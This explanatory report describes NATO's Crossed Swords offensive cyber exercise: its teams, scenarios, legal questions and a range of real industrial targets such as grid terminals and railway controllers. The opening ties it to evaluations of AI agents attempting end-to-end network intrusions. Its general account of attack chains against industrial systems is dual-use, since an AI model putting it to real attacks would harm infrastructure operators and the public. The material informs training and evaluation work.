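# Crossed Swords: how NATO countries train offensive cyber teams on a range, and what tests of AI intrusion can learn from it

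## What is Crossed Swords, and why do NATO countries train attackers together?

Crossed Swords is an annual exercise in which teams from NATO members and partner countries practise breaking into computer networks. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institute in Tallinn, Estonia, has held it since 2014, and organised several editions jointly with CERT.LV, the Latvian institution that responds to computer security incidents. The organisers build target networks for the exercise, connect real industrial equipment to them, and set the action in a conflict between invented countries. Crossed Swords trains the attackers, whereas most cyber exercises train defenders and have a few experts play the attacker.

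AI developers and government institutes now test whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many actions in a row towards a goal) can carry out an end-to-end intrusion. This is a whole attack on a network, from first reconnaissance to final effect, in which nobody does any of the stages for the agent. Human teams have attempted operations of this kind under observation at Crossed Swords for years, and the organisers have had to decide what to build, what to watch and when to help. They made those choices for a military purpose unrelated to AI.

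### Ranges and coloured teams

A cyber range is an isolated network of virtual and physical machines, built so that people can attack it safely. Virtual machines are simulated computers, and many can run on one physical server, so a modest amount of hardware can stand in for the offices, websites and internal systems of a sizeable organisation. After an attack, engineers can wipe everything and start again. Attackers need a range more than defenders do, because defenders can learn on the network they look after, while an attacker who practises on somebody's live network is likely to break the law or damage the network. Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi point out in *Crossed Swords* that some participants have the same industrial controllers in their own organisations but may not attack them there because the equipment is in use.

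Their paper is an insiders' account and the most detailed public description of the exercise. According to CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords Reached New Levels of Multinational and Interdisciplinary Cooperation*, Blumbergs founded the exercise and was its technical director, and Ottis was head of exercise control. The paper describes only the 2019 edition in detail, and later editions may differ.

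In cyber exercises, the red team conventionally attacks and the blue team defends. Crossed Swords keeps the names but changes some of the jobs. In 2019 the red team had about fifty members, all of them trainees. They were intruders with different specialities, forensic analysts who recover data from captured devices, soldiers and police officers for the physical side of the operation, and the officers in command. The blue team had at most four members, all experienced attackers, who played the adversary and the adversary's office staff. If the red team sent one of these imaginary employees a deceptive email, a blue team member judged whether it would fool a real person. A convincing email gave the attackers their foothold, which is their first access inside the target network.

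The white team controls the scenario and can give the attackers small hints when they drift too far from it or waste time. The yellow team monitors the range and shows the attackers, in near real time, which of their actions a watchful defender could detect. The green team's engineers build the network and keep it running. Four of the five teams therefore support the red team, which reverses the usual arrangement.

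### The centre in Tallinn and its larger exercise

NATO accredits the CCDCOE, but the centre's member countries fund and staff it, and it stands outside the NATO command structure, the chain of headquarters through which the alliance directs its forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023) reports that every NATO member sponsors the centre and that eight partner countries, including Japan, Ireland and Ukraine, contributed to it at the end of 2023. (Allied Command Transformation is the NATO headquarters in charge of developing how the alliance will fight.) Its *Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence* (2024) notes that the centre still coordinates education and training in cyber defence operations for all NATO bodies.

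In Cyber Coalition 2025, an exercise that NATO runs itself, participants practised protecting networks and critical infrastructure. It took place from 28 November to 4 December at Cyber Range 14 in Tallinn, a facility from which the CCDCOE has also directed Crossed Swords. Janes reported more than 1,300 participants, most of them working from their own countries, under the authority of the NATO Military Committee and the leadership of Allied Command Transformation. The CCDCOE and its partners run Crossed Swords, and this distance from NATO's chain of command probably makes it easier to hold an exercise about attack and to invite countries from outside NATO.

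The CCDCOE is better known for Locked Shields, a defensive exercise it has organised since 2010 (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). Locked Shields differs considerably from Crossed Swords in scale. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, some 4,000 experts from more than 40 countries took part in April 2024, and 18 multinational blue teams spent two days defending around 6,000 virtual systems against over 8,000 attacks. The defenders also had to report incidents, handle legal and forensic questions and manage public communication during the crisis. The red team served as the opposing force, delivering an average of well over 400 attacks to each blue team, and anything its members learned was incidental.

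An exercise of that size needs many skilled attackers, and Crossed Swords at first served to prepare them. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) described it as an event that the centre held before Locked Shields to train the specialists who formed the Locked Shields red teams. A year later, CERT.LV still expected many of the trainees to join the red team at the next Locked Shields. By 2023, this had become a secondary purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation presented Crossed Swords as the exercise that continues from where Locked Shields stops, moving from defence to attack, and listed the preparation of Locked Shields attackers as something it "also provides". The 2019 edition took place in January, a few months before Locked Shields in the spring, while recent editions have taken place in November or December.

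### From workshop to joint operation

Crossed Swords began as a purely technical workshop for red teams. Most of what the organisers have added since then is not technical. C4ISRNET reported that participants in the 2018 exercise, in Latvia, trained to work out who was behind an attack, to counterattack by stealth, and to coordinate cyber units with "kinetic" units, which use physical force. In 2019, the organisers added robotic ground vehicles as targets and a cyber command element, made up of officers who direct the technical teams towards a military goal but leave the technical work to them.

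Crossed Swords ran twice in 2020. At the first edition, in Riga, six nations jointly staffed the command element, and the action took place in several locations at once. Travel restrictions forced the second online. The CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely* (2020) describes a training audience split evenly between technical teams and command staff, so by then half of the trainees were learning to direct attacks rather than perform them. Military police also took part, collecting physical devices and handing them to the forensic analysts.

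The stated aim of the 2023 edition was "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations", meaning the complete sequence of an attack. In 2025, two cyber headquarters each acted for a fictional country. *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (Estonian World, 2025) adds that public bodies and private companies joined the military planning, with the protection of critical infrastructure in mind. *Maryland Guard Participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian Partners* (Hoover, 2026) reports that participants that year also used AI-driven tools. The organisers brought in AI agents in November 2026, according to *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). That edition's active phase ran from 2 to 6 November, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). The centre's announcement mentions a link with a separate exercise for special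 operations forces. It is reprinted in *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords”* (Mark, 2026), a blog post whose own commentary deserves no weight.

| Edition | Participants | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Latvia | 80 | 15 | C4ISRNET |
| January 2019, Tallinn | more than 100 | 21 | Cowan |
| 2020 (first), Riga | more than 120 | 26 | CERT.LV |
| 2020 (second), remote | nearly 120 | 20 | CCDCOE |
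| 2023 | not given | more than 20 | NATO Allied Command Transformation |
| 2025, Tallinn | 240 | around 40, or about 45 | Estonian World; Hoover |
| 2026, Tallinn | more than 250 | over 40 | Teige |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. For 2025, Estonian World and Hoover both give 240 participants but differ on the number of countries, and neither lists them. The dates also differ. The CCDCOE announced the start on 4 November in its list of news, while Hoover has the exercise running from 27 October to 7 November, which presumably includes the days of preparation. The number of editions is uncertain too. Biermann (2019), in *AFCYBER teams with allied partners for XS19*, called the 2019 edition the third. The organisers counted the first edition of 2020 as the sixth, which would make 2019 the fifth, but an unbroken annual run from 2014 would make 2019 the sixth. Perhaps the organisers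 did not count one of the early workshops.

Participant counts don't measure how many attackers the exercise trains, because a participant need not be a trainee. In 2019 there were more than a hundred participants and about fifty people in the red team. In the second edition of 2020, 74 of the nearly 120 participants were offensive specialists or members of cyber commands. The 240 people who took part in 2025 may therefore include far fewer who carried out attacks.

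Crossed Swords grew from 2018 to 2026 because more countries took part. The average delegation stayed at roughly five or six people.

### National capabilities in allied operations

NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. Its policy is to rely on what members with such forces are willing to lend. At the Warsaw summit in 2016, allied leaders reaffirmed that NATO's mandate was defensive and recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations, like air, land and sea. In the Brussels Summit Declaration of July 2018, they announced an agreement on how to integrate sovereign cyber effects, which allies provide voluntarily, into NATO operations and missions under strong political oversight. In military usage, an effect is the result a commander wants, such as stopping a train, rather than the technical steps that lead to it. NATO included the arrangement in AJP-3.20, its joint doctrine for cyberspace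 operations, in 2020.

"Sovereign" means that the country producing an effect keeps control of how it does so. A NATO commander can ask for an effect, and a country that has the means may offer to produce it or may decline. If it accepts, its own operators do the work with its own tools, under national orders and national law. The commander receives the result, but the country does not have to tell its allies how it was achieved.

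This suits governments that guard their methods closely, but it creates a difficulty. The people who ask for an effect and the people who deliver it belong to different organisations, often to different countries, and may never have worked together. A commander who doesn't understand intrusion may ask for something that needs months of preparation, or may fail to ask for something easy. In 2020, Carry Kangur, then head of cyber exercises at the CCDCOE, described the problem as aligning technical people with military decision-makers who do not always have a technical background. Major Marko Arik, who commanded the exercise's cyber headquarters that year, said there were "no standards or frameworks" for conducting cyber operations. His staff were using the exercise to develop an information system for planning them.

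In 2025, Estonia's Cyber Command led one of the two headquarters, and NATO's own cyber operations and cyber security centres led the other. Each headquarters represented an invented country, so neither staff played its real role, and there is no sign that they rehearsed the procedure by which NATO requests a cyber effect and a member country provides it. Crossed Swords gives national and NATO staff shared experience of offensive operations, but any benefit to the real procedure has to be inferred.

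### The case for training together

Blumbergs and colleagues surveyed other exercises and found that most trained defenders. Some exercises covered only decision-making or simulated only common attacks, and those for attackers were scarce, narrow or not publicly documented. The researchers argue that attackers and defenders both need practice, especially where they depend on each other in real operations. To their knowledge, they were the first to publish research on how to design an exercise for a red team.

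NATO Allied Command Transformation calls Crossed Swords unique, and that seems right among the allied exercises that the public can read about. Cyber Coalition focuses on protection. U.S. Cyber Command describes Cyber Flag, the multinational exercise that it leads, in terms of securing and defending networks and making them hostile to intruders. People from several countries did attack together at Cobra Gold 2026, a large American-backed exercise in Thailand, where all eight partner nations supplied members of the opposing force in the cyber part, according to DVIDS's *Integrated Operations* (2026). But they worked under the exercise's control group to make the scenario realistic, which is closer to the role of the red team at Locked Shields. Countries may also run offensive training in secret, and those with the strongest capabilities surely do.

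The small size of most delegations is another reason to train together, though the organisers do not make the argument in this form. Blumbergs and colleagues divide their fifty attackers into specialised groups and found that groups of six to ten experts work best. The average delegation is five or six people, so most of the countries that come to Tallinn would struggle to fill even one such group, let alone the whole team with its commanders, lawyers and soldiers. Large cyber powers can stage a full operation at home, but for a small country a joint exercise may be the only chance to see one from beginning to end. In 2025, for example, the Estonian Defence Forces led the headquarters and supplied many of the team leaders, and members of the Maryland National Guard served in the Estonians' teams.

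Another argument for the exercise is strategic. At the opening of the 2025 edition, Tõnis Saar, director of the centre that runs it, said in a statement carried by Estonian World that cyberspace calls for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". He gave no evidence that trained attackers deter anybody. Evidence of benefit is thin in general. Lieutenant Colonel Bob DeLuca of the Maryland Air National Guard told Hoover that the exercise let his people "measurably improve" their leadership, planning and detection, but the article reports no measurement. Blumbergs and colleagues say that developers and participants confirmed the learning benefits, but they leave the study of how much people learn and retain to future work.

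### Secrecy, escalation and a defensive alliance

Secrecy limits what allies can teach each other. A method of attack depends on a flaw that the target has not repaired, and the more people know about the flaw, the more likely it is to be repaired. Countries therefore have good reason to withhold their best methods from an exercise with more than forty nations, some of them outside the alliance. They are just as secretive about how they organise their operations. According to Blumbergs and colleagues, no nation had publicly disclosed the structure and chain of command it uses for combined cyber and physical operations, so the organisers had to devise one by experiment.

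Crossed Swords avoids this difficulty by having trainees find the weaknesses during the exercise, so nobody has to bring secret ones. The range contains real products with real flaws, and the attackers go through the whole process of discovery with some guidance from instructors. However, a country cannot find out at Crossed Swords whether its own hidden tools would work alongside an ally's or interfere with them. That would be useful to know for a NATO operation involving several members.

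A harder concern is escalation. Officers who have practised an attack many times may use it sooner in a crisis, and an adversary who watches them practise may assume the worst. The organisers rely on the scenario and on legal advisers to address this, so far as they address it at all. In the 2019 design, the fictional aggressor, Crimsonia, damages its small neighbour Berylia so seriously that its actions amount to an armed attack, which permits Berylia to strike back in self-defence. Legal advisers at every level of command have to consider whether a response is necessary and proportionate, how it would affect third parties, and what the team may do when the adversary routes an attack through a neutral country. The paper describing the design explicitly leaves some questions open, such as whether the attackers may lawfully disguise themselves as a group widely associated with a third state.

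The 2023 scenario removed part of this footing. NATO Allied Command Transformation described it as a "non-Article 5 situation", referring to the North Atlantic Treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The friendly state was in a dispute with a hostile one, and the trainees were still to conduct offensive operations. This is arguably more realistic, because most hostile activity in cyberspace stays well below the level of war. However, the legal grounds for hitting back are narrower in this setting, and a misjudged operation has more room to make the dispute worse.

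It is odd for members of a defensive alliance to rehearse attacks under its emblem. For years the organisers handled this by describing the exercise as defensive. Blumbergs and colleagues place it within "responsive cyber defence", which means acting inside an attacker's own systems to stop or answer an attack. The idea is coherent, since a country under attack may have no other way to make it stop. But under that heading in 2019, the red team infiltrated networks by stealth, took over industrial equipment and disabled it, and it is hard to see what an openly offensive exercise would have added. The CCDCOE still called the second edition of 2020 a "cyber defence exercise", though in the final phase the teams were told to cause as much disruption in the enemy's systems as possible. The descriptions from 2023 and 2025 are franker, but the public evidence suggests that the attacks themselves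 have changed less than the wording.

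## How does a Crossed Swords team carry out an operation?

The trainees at Crossed Swords play the forces of a small country under cyberattack. They examine the damage, work out where the attack came from, and then break into the attacker's networks to stop it. In 2019 they had three consecutive days for this, representing a single fast-paced 24-hour operation. The organisers of that edition published its chain of command, the jobs of its teams and how they steered the exercise. Later studies, partly by the same people, cover the command staff in 2021 and 2022.

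### The quarrel between Berylia and Crimsonia

Blumbergs and colleagues set the action on the Cyberbian islands, a fictional group in which each island is a sovereign country. Berylia, the trainees' side, is the smallest. It has a modest military and belongs to NATO, and its economy depends mainly on making electronics. Crimsonia is the largest, with a strong military, rich natural resources and no allies. Revalia is small, self-sufficient and neutral. Its neutrality is useful to the scenario's writers because an attack can pass through a neutral country on its way to the target.

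The organisers escalate the conflict from one edition to the next. Crimsonia has crippled Berylian infrastructure with cyberattacks, misused a neutral country's systems, planted insiders and double agents, set up blockades and, at the extreme, invaded. The level of conflict determines what the lawyers will allow and whether the team's soldiers can operate on enemy territory.

The 2019 edition had six training objectives. Two of them describe the main steps of the operation. The trainees first examine a defended system for signs of compromise and gather technical evidence of who carried out the attack (technical attribution), and then they infiltrate the adversary's systems. Another objective is stealth, including the ability to judge which methods suit fast covert work. The other three are largely about organisation. The trainees should work as one team, learn to manage an operation and share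 information as well as take over systems, and explore how cyber and physical actions depend on each other.

### Who commands whom

The 2019 chain of command had three levels. A cyber commander, who was also a trainee, decided which effects the operation needed and coordinated the work towards them. Below the commander, the red team leader group consisted of the overall red team leader, an intelligence officer, and an operations security officer, whose job was to keep the team from giving itself away. This group turned the commander's decisions into tasks for the leaders of five sub-teams, who directed the specialists.

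| Sub-team | Main work | What the others gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side attacks | Deceiving the adversary's computer users | The first foothold, and lasting access after it |
| Networks and exploits | Mapping networks, finding and using software flaws, attacking specialised systems such as radio networks and industrial controllers | Knowledge of the network and control of its machines |
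| Web applications | Breaking into websites and the databases behind them | Passwords, emails, source code, and a way into internal services |
| Battlefield forensics | Recovering data from phones, computers, memory and disks | Intelligence from captured devices |
| Physical operations | Forced or covert entry, surveillance, seizing equipment, capturing people | Hardware for the forensic analysts, and information from the field |

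The organisers prefer sub-teams of six to ten because this size balances capability against ease of management. It also fits ordinary military practice fairly well. In *The Optimal Organisational Structure for Cyber Operations based on Exercise Lessons*, Arik, Venables and Ottis cite an interview with a former officer, whose rule of thumb was that a commander should have at most seven subordinates. A red team leader with five sub-team leaders stays within that limit, but the leader of a ten-person sub-team exceeds it.

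Blumbergs and colleagues chose to divide the red team by speciality. Giving each stage of the intrusion to a different group would have left most trainees idle for much of the exercise. Division by speciality keeps everybody busy but requires many handovers, since an intrusion that starts with a deceptive email and ends at an industrial controller needs the skills of several groups. The red team at Locked Shields 2022 had nearly the same structure, with client-side, network and web groups and a fourth group to manage access. The structure has therefore been used beyond a single edition of one exercise, though the two events share many of their people.

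### How the scenario makes the groups need each other

The organisers write the technical scenario first, deciding which systems they want the trainees to attack, how those systems depend on each other and which routes lead to them. They then write the political story, which supplies the background, the intelligence on what has happened, the reason for responding, the objectives and the rules of engagement (orders that set what a force may do, to whom and when). Working in this order lets them try out new equipment each year, since they can always invent a reason for Crimsonia to own it. It also means the commander chooses among targets that the organisers picked for their training value, whereas a real staff would first have to find out what targets exist and which of them matter.

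The organisers design nearly all of the range's challenges so that no sub-team can solve one alone. Suppose the commander wants a train stopped, which was one of the tasks in 2019. The client-side group deceives one of the adversary's staff and gains a foothold in an office network. The web group takes passwords from a database. Meanwhile, soldiers seize a laptop, and the forensic group recovers information from it that helps the team find a way to the railway's control system. The network group then has to work out how the control equipment communicates before it can take command of the equipment. The intelligence officer needs to notice that these finds are connected, and the operations security officer may want the team to slow down. This sequence is an illustration, but Blumbergs and colleagues assign each kind of work in it to the group or officer named here.

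The forensic group is the main link between the computer specialists and the soldiers. It analyses both what the cyber groups extract from the networks and what the soldiers bring in from the field. The physical side has its own instructors, some from the NATO special operations school. The exercise already combined cyber and physical work before the 2019 design. In 2017, according to Federal Times, a mixed team that included special forces had to retrieve electronic equipment and storage devices as part of a mission to regain control of a military system.

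The scenario contains more than anyone can finish in the time, so the commander has to decide which objectives matter most and where to concentrate people. A poor decision can lose the mission even if every specialist performs well. Complete success has been rare, and the organisers treat failure as a normal outcome. They also accept, and sometimes encourage, routes they did not plan, provided the result still serves the mission. At the first edition of 2020, Ottis told CERT.LV that participants had "freedom to experiment and a licence to fail" and had to decide for themselves how to achieve an effect.

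### Hints and footholds

The organisers give their hints through people who work next to the trainees. A strategic adviser from the white team sits with the cyber commander, and each sub-team has a liaison who watches its work and can advise its leader. Blumbergs and colleagues say the white team typically has no more than two people, so they probably count the liaisons separately.

Decoys are one reason liaisons give hints. The organisers place false targets on the range to lure the attackers into revealing their methods, and a sub-team can spend hours on one while learning little after the first hour. A liaison can prevent further delay by giving a hint to the leader, who still has to decide what to do with it and how to redirect the group. An intruder in a real network would have no such help, but specialists who fly in for three days gain little from spending one of those days on a fake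 server. However, reaching a target with a hint is weaker evidence of a team's skill than reaching it without one.

Footholds work differently because they depend on the blue team members who play the adversary's office staff. These players open or ignore attachments, follow links and browse the websites in the game, and they judge both the quality of an attempt and the sophistication of its delivery. Their experience as attackers may make them harder to fool than ordinary office workers. Blumbergs and colleagues publish no scoring scale for this judgement.

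The white team directly controls the blue team and uses it to manage the attackers' progress through the adversary's networks, including when they gain a foothold. If the client-side group fails for too long, other groups that depend on its access may have nothing to do, so the organisers have a strong reason to let a mediocre attempt succeed. How often they have done so is not public.

### What the lawyers have to answer

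The organisers introduce legal problems as events in the scenario, so the command staff and their legal advisers have to discuss them during the operation. Most of the problems come from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers on how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

The advisers first establish which body of law applies, because the rules in peacetime differ from those in an armed conflict. They also have to establish who may act. In the exercise, only bodies affiliated with the state, such as its military or intelligence services, may respond on its behalf. A state that another state has wronged can take countermeasures, acts that would normally be unlawful, to make the wrong stop. Even in self-defence, each of Berylia's responses has to be necessary and proportionate. In the railway task, the trainees had to take control of the railway's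 stations "to stop or derail the train". These options are very different for a lawyer, because a derailment can kill people whom a stopped train would only delay.

An operation can also affect people and countries outside the conflict. A trap on a public website may catch unrelated visitors, so the lawyers ask whether the team can confine the effect to the intended systems and places. The team should verify its targets and choose its methods with constant care, as far as circumstances allow. When Crimsonia routes a cyberattack through Revalia, or flies a drone through Revalian airspace, the red team may not be free to act against the immediate source of the attack, because it is in a country that has done nothing wrong.

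Teams use disguise to meet the objective of stealth, though the organisers leave its legality partly open. A team can hide its identity altogether, or it can run a false-flag operation, copying the habits of a known group of attackers so that the adversary blames somebody else. A false flag may draw a country into the conflict if most observers associate the copied group with that country, but a technically able red team will still find the tactic tempting.

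In the 2019 design, the red team could complete its mission only if its actions were lawful. This gave the legal advisers considerable power in principle, but they seem to have had less in practice. *Planning Cyberspace Operations*, by Arik, Venables and Ottis, surveyed the staff of the cyber headquarters at the December 2021 edition, and the legal advisers said they wanted to be more involved in planning. Early involvement matters because a lawyer who first sees a plan when it is finished can do little except approve or stop it.

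### Problems in the headquarters

The same survey gives the best public evidence of how well the command side worked. Of 23 staff members, 19 answered on the second-to-last day of the exercise. About 65% judged that their role did not match their abilities, fewer than half understood the operational environment, and only just over half had the software they needed. The staff were also unclear about the mission. The respondents gave 19 different descriptions of cyber operations, though people rarely write identical definitions in their own words. But Arik and colleagues also found that 73% of the staff did not understand the basic terms in a uniform way. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points, and most of the answers are self-assessments, but they still strongly suggest that the headquarters did not run smoothly.

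Some of the trouble came from the design of the exercise. Uko Valtenberg, who commanded the headquarters that year, said in an interview that it was meant to plan at the operational level but also had tactical elements, and that it lacked a few roles, such as cyber intelligence. The staff joined the operation in its second phase, just before the planned attack, so they missed much of the preparation. In a real operation, that would include months of collecting intelligence and selecting targets. Valtenberg wanted rules of engagement, a mandate to operate in the adversary's territory, a full picture of the adversary and a first list of proposed targets before planning began. He also wanted every unit to agree on what words such as "degrade", "disrupt" and "destroy" mean. Without that agreement, a unit told to disrupt a power station may damage it beyond repair.

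The organisers acted on some of this in 2022. They added mentors to the headquarters to pass on experience to newer officers, and the commander had complete authority over the tactical units, which were offensive and defensive teams. The staff used the military decision-making process, a standard step-by-step method for understanding a mission, comparing possible plans and writing orders. It assumes that the enemy behaves predictably and follows a doctrine, which is doubtful for hackers, so Arik proposed adding a method for gathering intelligence on the cyber environment.

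Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that most trainees arrive as individuals and have never worked together. Arik and colleagues, who studied the 2022 edition, note that such groups have no time to go through the usual stages of becoming an effective team. The leader of the Locked Shields red team, who prepares that team with a two-day workshop and rigorous screening, told them that badly matched teams are a known cause of mission failure. The arrangement is somewhat realistic for the command staff, because an allied headquarters might well form in haste during a crisis. It is less realistic for the specialists, because a country that lends its attackers to an operation would presumably send a group that had worked together for a long time.

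### What had changed by 2025

In 2021 one member of the headquarters staff suggested having several headquarters, and by 2025 there were two. *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (Hoover, 2025) lists five main objectives for that year: strategic-level command and control, tactical cyber operations, work across military domains, public-private partnership, and validating technology. Only one is plainly about carrying out attacks, whereas the 2019 list was mostly about what the red team had to learn.

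*Exercise Crossed Swords*, by Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 edition, lists several groups that the 2019 design did not have. A headquarters commanded some of the offensive units, while others were "volunteers". The organisers wanted to test frameworks for civilian volunteers, and call them an "IT-Army", the name of the group that Ukraine's government called for in 2022 to attack Russian targets. Volunteers give a commander more people but few ways to control them. They may attack a system that a military team is secretly watching, and the team could lose its access because of the attention this draws. Using volunteers is also hard to reconcile with the earlier rule that only bodies affiliated with the state may respond on its behalf. The state may become legally responsible for their actions if a headquarters directs them, but a headquarters that doesn't direct them can't promise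 that those actions will be proportionate.

The 2025 exercise also included threat hunters, who search a network for intruders that its defences have missed, and specialists in digital forensics and incident response. In 2019, the trainees themselves had examined a compromised system before going on the attack. The 2025 organisers also used the Authentic Digital Emblem, a project of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The emblem is meant to mark computers that the laws of war protect, as a red cross marks an ambulance. Having to check for it gives attackers a concrete way to verify targets, a duty that the 2019 design left to the judgement of the team and its lawyers.

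Private companies joined the planning of the response for the first time. mnemonic, a security company that took part, describes a new Critical Infrastructure Task Force that brought together participants from critical infrastructure sectors. The company helped commanders understand, plan and conduct cyber operations within private infrastructure. Including such firms makes sense because companies own much of what an enemy would attack in a crisis, and officers who plan to act inside a power company's network need to know how it works and what they might break. DeLuca, the Maryland officer, told Hoover that immediate coordination with infrastructure owners helped make the exercise feel like a real national defence operation. Both accounts come from participants with good reason to be positive, and neither gives an example of a decision that a company changed.

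Dall and Hladky list these groups but don't show the chain of command that connected them. It is also unclear from the public descriptions whether the two headquarters fought each other, worked as allies or faced the same problem separately. This would make a large difference to the attackers, because their adversary in 2019 was a handful of organisers who managed the red team's progress, while a rival headquarters with its own threat hunters would have good reason to stop them.

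## What does the range contain, and how realistic are its industrial targets?

The Crossed Swords range consists of a few hundred virtual computers with real industrial, military and telecommunications equipment attached. The organisers of the 2019 edition published its size and a list of targets. The controllers and the messages they exchange are the same as in working plants. The published accounts contain much less about the electrical grid or railway that the controllers are supposed to run, and almost nothing about the safety systems and staff that would hinder an attacker.

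### Virtual machines and physical equipment

The 2019 range had around 200 virtual machines, according to Blumbergs and colleagues. Some made up the core network and a simulated internet, and others belonged to the red team. The rest formed the target networks, which included decoys as well as ordinary Windows and Linux workstations that reproduced the structure of a business office. The number of genuine targets was therefore well below 200, though the organisers did not publish a breakdown.

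Later ranges were larger. The CCDCOE deployed over 300 virtual machines for the remote edition of 2020, and NATO Allied Command Transformation counted 400 systems in 2023. "Systems" may include physical devices, so the growth may be smaller than it looks. Locked Shields had 5,500 systems in 2023, shared among many teams. If the organisers divided the systems evenly, each Locked Shields team had about 330 in 2024, so the attackers at Crossed Swords face a network about as large as the one a single Locked Shields team defends.

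The organisers see the exercise's modest size as an advantage because it lets them try out new and unorthodox technology. It probably also makes hardware easier to provide, since an exercise with one red team needs only one robotic vehicle, whereas Locked Shields would need one for each defending team or some way of sharing.

When software can't simulate a device, the organisers connect the real one to the range. Industry supplies much of this equipment. The partners in 2019 included the vehicle maker Milrem Robotics and the drone maker Threod, according to GREYCORTEX (2019), a network-monitoring company that took part. In 2018, the Latvian mobile operator LMT and a large builder of electricity grids helped with the design, according to CyberScoop's *The reason a recent international cyber-exercise was so unique*.

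The 2018 range recreated the network of a major military base in a fictional country, along with the very different networks of its telephone and power companies. An adversary had come in through these companies and planted a logic bomb, malicious code that waits for a set moment. It would have brought down the country's national defence system in less than 48 hours. The trainees had to trace the intrusion back through civilian networks that military specialists rarely see, and later sent troops across a border to fetch a server. Aare Reintam, who managed the centre's technical exercises, told CyberScoop that the military has "a black box problem" because it depends on such networks without knowing how they work.

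### Controllers, terminals and protocols

Three industrial technologies come up repeatedly in the list of targets. One is the programmable logic controller, a small, sturdy computer that controls a machine. Many times a second, it reads inputs such as switches and temperature sensors, runs a short program, and sets outputs such as motors and valves. A factory may have hundreds of them.

A remote terminal unit does a similar job for a site that a control centre manages from a distance, such as an electrical substation. It reports measurements to the centre and carries out the centre's commands, for example to open a circuit breaker and cut off a line.

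An industrial protocol is the set of rules for the messages that these devices exchange. Somebody who understands the protocol can tell a command from a routine status report and write a valid command. Engineers designed many of these protocols for closed networks in which every device could be trusted, so a device that receives a command often cannot check who sent it. An intruder who gets onto such a network and can write valid commands may not need to break into the controller.

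### The published targets

Blumbergs and colleagues list ten targets that the organisers introduced over the years up to 2019. *Specialized Cyber Red Team Responsive Computer Network Operations*, the 2019 doctoral thesis by the exercise's founder, Blumbergs, adds three more. Neither publication gives a date for each target, so a single edition may not have included all thirteen.

| Target | Equipment or protocol | Effect the team had to achieve |
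|---|---|---|
| Bunker door | Siemens S7-1200 controllers, PROFINET protocol | Open or close the door remotely |
| Alarm system | Paradox alarm protecting the door | Obtain the PIN code remotely before opening the door |
| Surveillance camera | Network camera with a web interface | Gain full control |
| Power grid | Martem remote terminal unit, IEC 60870-5-104 protocol | Turn the power supply off or on |
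| Drones | Threod aircraft | Take over the steering and video, or destroy the drone |
| Ground vehicles | Milrem robotic vehicles, playing a tank force | Gain full control |
| Ship navigation | AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their positions | Control the ship and show false ships on tracking displays |
| Military radio | Data network based on Harris radios | Obtain the encryption keys and infiltrate the network |
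| Mobile base stations | LMT stations connected to the operator's actual network | Read an enemy agent's text messages and locate the agent |
| 4G mobile network | Ericsson equipment | Gain access and attack the devices connected to it |
| Railway | Siemens S7-1200 controller, s7comm+ protocol | Control the stations in order to stop or derail the train |
| Anonymising network | I2P, which hides who is communicating with whom | Intercept and alter the adversary's commands to its hacked machines |
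| Wireless sensors | Defendec ground sensors | Track the position of enemy troops |

The team succeeds against the radio, the sensors and the base stations once it can read the information they carry. For the door, the vehicles, the grid and the train, it also has to make a physical object do something. Some targets depend on others. The team has to disable or bypass the alarm before the door opens, and the door may matter only because it blocks the soldiers.

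### The power grid

In the exercise, the usual purpose of attacking the grid was to cut off electricity to an enemy military base. The attackers first had to reach the network on which the remote terminal unit received commands. They then had to work out how the unit and its control centre communicated, find the messages that controlled the supply, and send their own. They didn't have to damage the unit or even log in to it.

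They did have to know what each command would switch. The protocol, usually called IEC-104, is an international standard, but each operator decides which numbered point corresponds to which breaker. On a real grid, an attacker who knows the protocol but not these assignments may black out a hospital instead of the base. How much of this the trainees have to discover depends on the number of breakers in the range, which the organisers haven't published.

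The task centres on a real flaw. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *Martem TELEM-GW6/GWM (Update B)* (2018) that the terminal did not authenticate control commands, so a rogue device could take control of the industrial process. The agency gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and noted that energy companies used the product in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. It credited Blumbergs and Arturs Danilevics, a colleague at CERT.LV, with reporting this flaw and several others in the same equipment.

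According to the same advisory, an operator could in most cases close this gap by configuring the terminal properly, for instance by making it accept connections only from known partners. The trainees therefore attack a real product that a careful operator would have configured more safely. The target is still reasonably realistic. In the paper that describes the flaws, Blumbergs expects many systems to remain unrepaired indefinitely, because updating equipment in continuous use is slow and some operators never do it. A more serious limitation is that the flaws have been public since 2018, so a later team could read about them in the advisory instead of having to find them, which was a hard problem for the first teams.

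### From real operations to the range

The attacks on the grid and the bunker door come from operations against working companies. In *Remote Exploit Development for Cyber Red Team Computer Network Operations*, Blumbergs describes a red team that targeted European energy and automation firms under rules the operators set. The team could affect only a designated part of the production network, and it had to report its progress and confirm its plans. Within those limits, it disabled part of a power grid and modified an industrial process.

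The team's own experience gives some idea of how hard the same tasks are for trainees. The team had worked with industrial systems before but not with these protocols, and it learned which devices the target used only when the operation began. To attack the automation company, it built a replica with help from engineers and from Siemens, the manufacturer. The replica had only two controllers, a motor, a switch and an engineer's workstation, but the network carried nearly 50,000 messages in 24 seconds, of which only one or two changed the state of the process. The team needed up to three days to identify those messages and understand them well enough to control the equipment.

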